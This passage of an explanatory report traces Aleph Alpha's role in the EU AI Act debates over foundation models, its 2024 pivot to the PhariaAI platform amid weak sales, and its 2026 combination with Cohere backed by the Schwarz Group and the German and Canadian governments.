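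Rejecting the tiers was an odd way to protect Aleph Alpha, if that was the government's aim. The upper tier would have burdened mainly American competitors such as OpenAI and Google, so self-regulation would have spared them more than Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore accuses the European start-ups of doing "the dirty work" of the large American firms. A more charitable reading is that nobody knew in November 2023 where the line between the tiers would fall, and a company that had just announced half a billion dollars in funding could reasonably expect to cross it one day. Even the lower tier included documentation and copyright duties that Andrulis had objected to.

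### Who can fix a faulty model

The government also had a principled argument for its position, which people with no stake in Aleph Alpha shared. The argument was that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on where it is used. Ronja Kemmer of the opposition Christian Democrats gave the committee the example of emotion recognition, which is sensitive when security agencies use it but was helping autistic children in a project in southern Germany. She argued that the law should likewise judge foundation models by their concrete applications. On this view, a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, while the company that puts it into a hospital or a personnel department knows the setting and can be held responsible.

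Many AI experts objected that this would make the wrong company responsible. If a model has a security hole or a bias from its training data, the fault passes into every product built on it. The companies selling those products usually cannot inspect the data or retrain the model, so they can only test for the fault, work around it or stop using the model. Hundreds of companies, many of them smaller than the developer, would each have to run the same tests. An expert at a Science Media Center (2024) briefing in January said that compliance costs were typically no problem for start-ups building advanced foundation models, because development was so expensive anyway, but were a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized firms. This weakens Andrulis's argument about small companies, since most of those affected by the Act would be customers of model developers.

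Defenders of the German position could reply that customers do not need to repair a model if they know enough about it to choose another or limit its use, and that developers can supply this information through model cards and contracts. Andrulis had told the Bundestag that companies using AI in high-risk areas needed transparency about their supplier's methods and control over the environment in which the system ran. But a customer has little power to demand such information from a dominant supplier, and under the non-paper a developer that withheld it would at first have faced no penalty. The final Act requires developers to provide that information and leaves the company that deploys a high-risk system responsible for how it is used.

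## Aleph Alpha's change of strategy and its combination with Cohere, 2024 to 2026

Aleph Alpha's sales ended up affecting its future more than the rules it had argued against in 2023. In late August 2024, weeks after the AI Act came into force, the company announced a new strategy and stopped trying to match the models of developers such as OpenAI and Meta. Two years later it signed an agreement to become part of Cohere, a larger Canadian developer.

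### PhariaAI

The new strategy centred on PhariaAI, which the company marketed as an "operating system for generative AI". The software gives a customer's employees chatbots and other tools, and works with language models from Aleph Alpha or its rivals. Bergen reported that the company still planned to develop large language models but no longer built its business around them.

Andrulis told him, "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model." He said the field had become concentrated in a few companies and an expensive race for computing power had followed. In April 2023, economy ministry officials had said the country needed a German model. Andrulis did not dispute the need, but he thought it did not justify the investment.

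The administration of Baden-Württemberg, the company's home state, was an early user. In July 2024 Aleph Alpha announced that state employees would soon use its system to manage files, search through documents and write emails. One part of the system ran on Aleph Alpha's own model and another on a model from its French rival Mistral, so even a friendly home government did not rely on Aleph Alpha's model alone. Software that works with several models made it easier for the state to replace one of them. The state also stayed with European developers, as Habeck had asked.

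### Sales and customers

The company had projected sales of €5.9 million for 2023 but made just under €1 million. Business then picked up, and by September 2024 it had roughly 200 employees and about €20 million in annual recurring revenue, according to two people familiar with its finances cited by Bergen. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the contracts in force at a given time, so a growing company may take in much less than that during the year. Aleph Alpha had told investors to expect total revenue of €20 million for 2024 and €70 million for 2025.

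Andrulis would not discuss sales figures, except to say that the company was on track to beat its targets for the year. He said it had 30 to 40 customers and that 90 to 95% of its business was German. On these figures, an average customer was worth €500,000 to €700,000 a year.

It is hard to tell how much of this demand came from customers who were not shareholders. The 2023 package included €60 million in orders that investors had promised to place. If spread evenly over four years, those orders would provide €15 million a year, or three-quarters of the recurring revenue.

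### Why the company left the race

Andrulis emphasised the cost of training, which was a real obstacle. Several American start-ups had dropped similar ambitions after their founders took jobs at Microsoft, Google or Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral kept pursuing theirs, but they relied on large technology companies for cash and computing power.

A young European company could still raise the money, as Mistral did. In December 2023, a month after the announcement in Berlin, Mistral raised €385 million, three and a half times the equity that Aleph Alpha had just raised. By June 2024 it was valued at $6 billion. Mistral released several new models in those months, while Aleph Alpha made no notable updates to Luminous. Aleph Alpha could probably have raised more as well, so its limited budget was partly its own choice. It had turned down Intel's offer, and Andrulis described the 2023 round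 as oversubscribed, meaning that investors had offered more than the company accepted.

People close to the company also blamed slow decisions. Insiders described the months around the funding round as turbulent, with managers debating whether to launch a chatbot, expand abroad or bring in Intel. Some of Bergen's sources said that investors had considered looking for a new chief executive before deciding to hire a chief operating officer. Retterath, the board's chair, denied that the directors had considered replacing Andrulis. German media reported missed sales targets, product delays, customer complaints and departures of senior staff. Andrulis said that "of course" he thought the company should be moving faster, but he considered its strategy more developed than those of its competitors.

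Thomas Odenwald, who left Aleph Alpha in April 2024 after four months as a vice president, partly blamed German business culture. He said many German companies were poor at taking risks and deciding quickly. This criticism applies to Aleph Alpha's customers as much as to the company.

Andrulis had concentrated on German customers despite pressure from some colleagues to expand internationally. "We cannot disappoint our German partners," he said. The market research firm IDC expected German-speaking countries to spend $330 billion on computing and software in 2026, less than a third of the European total. That market is small for a company competing with OpenAI, but its size hardly limited Aleph Alpha, which had €20 million in revenue. Ensthaler, the early investor, saw the German focus as an advantage because customers there faced particular privacy and regulatory requirements that Aleph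 Alpha was well placed to help them meet.

People close to the company also mentioned the pressure of being a national champion, which is the hardest of these explanations to test. Political attention gave Aleph Alpha access to ministers and large companies. It also led the public to expect a German OpenAI from a firm of about 60 people, and it may have made a focus on German customers feel like an obligation. The explanation comes mainly from unnamed insiders, who may have had their own reasons to blame this pressure rather than management.

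Training costs best explain why Aleph Alpha stopped competing with the leading models, but they explain its 2023 sales less well. A company that misses its target by more than 80% usually has a problem with its product or its selling, although better models from richer rivals may have contributed to it. Adrian Locher of the Berlin investment firm Merantix thought the new strategy could still work. He told Bergen that specialised applications for particular industries might flourish in Europe, and that Aleph Alpha did not have to become the "OpenAI of Europe" to succeed.

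### New management and a stronger shareholder

Habeck left office on 6 May 2025, when Friedrich Merz's government replaced Olaf Scholz's, and he had no official part in what followed. The new government set up a ministry for digital affairs under the Christian Democrat Karsten Wildberger, who became the government's main spokesman on Aleph Alpha.

On 28 July 2025 the company told the EU's AI Office that it intended to sign only the transparency and copyright chapters of the code of practice, not the one on systemic risk. Bertuzzi linked the decision to the company's move from frontier models to services for businesses, including fine-tuning other developers' models. The company was no longer trying to build models that might have fallen under the Act's stricter rules.

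The government was meanwhile working with other suppliers. In late 2025 Wildberger's ministry, the BMDS, was preparing a partnership with France, Mistral and SAP on AI for public administration. The four planned to sign a binding agreement by mid-2026, and the partnership was open to other European providers. SAP had been one of Aleph Alpha's new investors in 2023.

The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported that Andrulis was ousted as chief executive only months before the deal with Cohere. By April 2026 Ilhan Scheer was co-chief executive. Samuel Weinbach, the other founder, stayed on as one of two heads of research.

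The Schwarz Group owned more than 20% of Aleph Alpha by then, according to The Decoder. Thomas Knüwer had reported that the 2023 investors together received about 20%. If both figures are right, the group must have increased its stake in the meantime. The foundation of the group's owner, Dieter Schwarz, was already paying for most of Aleph Alpha's research, so the company depended on Schwarz's organizations for both capital and research funding.

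Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build general models as strong as the best, but it kept developing models. Reuters later wrote that the company had abandoned large language models, but Scheer still described it in April 2026 as a developer of "specialized large language models". In October Aleph Alpha released a new one, Kolibri, for public administration and industry. It also published research on running models faster and on reducing invented answers in systems that draw on a customer's documents.

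### The agreement with Cohere

Cohere, based in Toronto, sells language models and workplace software to companies and governments. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, put Cohere's 2025 revenue at $240 million and its September 2025 valuation at $7 billion.

On 24 April 2026 the two companies announced in Berlin that they planned to "join forces". Wildberger and his Canadian counterpart, Evan Solomon, attended. In the joint press release, Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026), the companies of the Schwarz Group pledged to lead Cohere's next funding round with €500 million in "structured financing", a term for arrangements more complicated than a plain purchase of shares, such as loans that can turn into shares. The companies did not specify what form the financing would take.

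The companies announced that STACKIT, the Schwarz Group's cloud service, would be the "technical backbone" of the venture. In 2024 Andrulis had told Bergen that he preferred investors who did not require Aleph Alpha to buy computing power from them. The new plan tied the main investor's money much more closely to its data centres, although the companies mentioned no obligation to buy.

Cohere's shareholders were to receive around 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's around 10%, according to a Handelsblatt report that Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) cited for Reuters. The Financial Times and Handelsblatt put the combined company's value at about $20 billion, which would make Aleph Alpha's share worth about $2 billion, or €1.7 billion. That is roughly three times the €550 million implied by the 2023 round, if investors received about 20% of the shares for their €110 million. But the $20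 billion figure depended on a steep rise in Cohere's value. At Cohere's 2025 valuation, the same split would make Aleph Alpha worth a little under $800 million.

The companies signed a binding agreement on 16 September 2026. Cohere announced a combined workforce of more than 1,000 and joint headquarters in Berlin and Toronto, with Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office remaining as a research centre. In April the plan had been for a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany, as BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* reported, so the new arrangement was a gain for the German side, at least on paper. Scheer was to become Cohere's chief operating officer and Weinbach its chief research officer, while Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez was to remain chief executive.

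Through Cohere, Aleph Alpha would also return to the competition in frontier AI that it had left in 2024. Gomez spoke of a "Canadian-German champion at the frontier". Riehl (2026) reports in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that Weinbach said yes when asked whether the combined company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Merger or purchase

The companies called the deal a merger or a "business combination". Gomez told journalists in Berlin that "this merger enables us to grow faster," Mukherjee and Pasquini reported for Reuters. Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, gave slightly more detail, saying that Cohere was "bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere" and would then merge the two.

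Reuters wrote from the start that Cohere had agreed to buy Aleph Alpha. A source familiar with the deal told BetaKit the same, and dpa called it a takeover in all but name. The terms support this description, since Cohere's shareholders get nine-tenths of the combined company, which keeps Cohere's name and chief executive. In economic terms, Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha and paying in shares, though "merger" may accurately describe the legal form.

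### Two governments as shareholders

On 29 October 2026 Cohere announced a funding round of up to C$7 billion (about €4.7 billion) at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (about €23.9 billion). The Schwarz Group led the round, and Nvidia and the Canadian government were among the other investors. *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026), a dpa report in the Pforzheimer-Zeitung, credits the Schwarz Group with billions in its headline but gives a sum only for the whole round. The €500 million pledged in April remains the only published figure for the group's contribution.

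Riehl noted that Mistral had raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of €21 billion. Investors therefore valued Mistral and Cohere similarly. Mistral was worth about twelve times the $2 billion implied for Aleph Alpha, its supposed German counterpart in the 2023 debates.

Canada committed up to C$1.6 billion (about €1.1 billion), which would buy roughly 4% of Cohere at the round's valuation. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) describes the investment as a big step towards digital sovereignty for Canada. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that the investment came with a promise that the company would stay Canadian.

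Germany had also been seeking assurances. In its September press release, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". The likely content of these safeguards became clearer on 26 November, when the digital ministry confirmed that the federal government would take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic €1. The finance ministry had approved the purchase, which comes with extensive special rights. Knauth (2026) reported in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* that, according to a digital ministry spokesperson, Cohere had committed itself to securing jobs, research and investment in Germany and to helping make the country more competitive in AI. The government was also examining a larger stake.

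These commitments concern economic activity in Germany. They could protect the Heidelberg research centre, but would not by themselves make Cohere a German supplier or exempt it from Canadian law. Cohere can still offer sovereignty in Andrulis's sense, because customers can run its software on their own infrastructure, independently of the large American data centre operators. But it offers less of what Habeck wanted in 2023, when he argued for European companies.

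Wildberger was more enthusiastic, saying of the deal that "a global AI champion will emerge." The federal government was also set to become an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders help establish a supplier, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*.

The companies still needed final regulatory approval when they signed in September, and Riehl expected the deal to close before the end of the year. Some reports have since described Cohere as a Canadian-German company with a head office in Berlin, as if the two had already combined. No public report of a closing had appeared by 26 November 2026, when dpa still described the companies as having agreed to combine.
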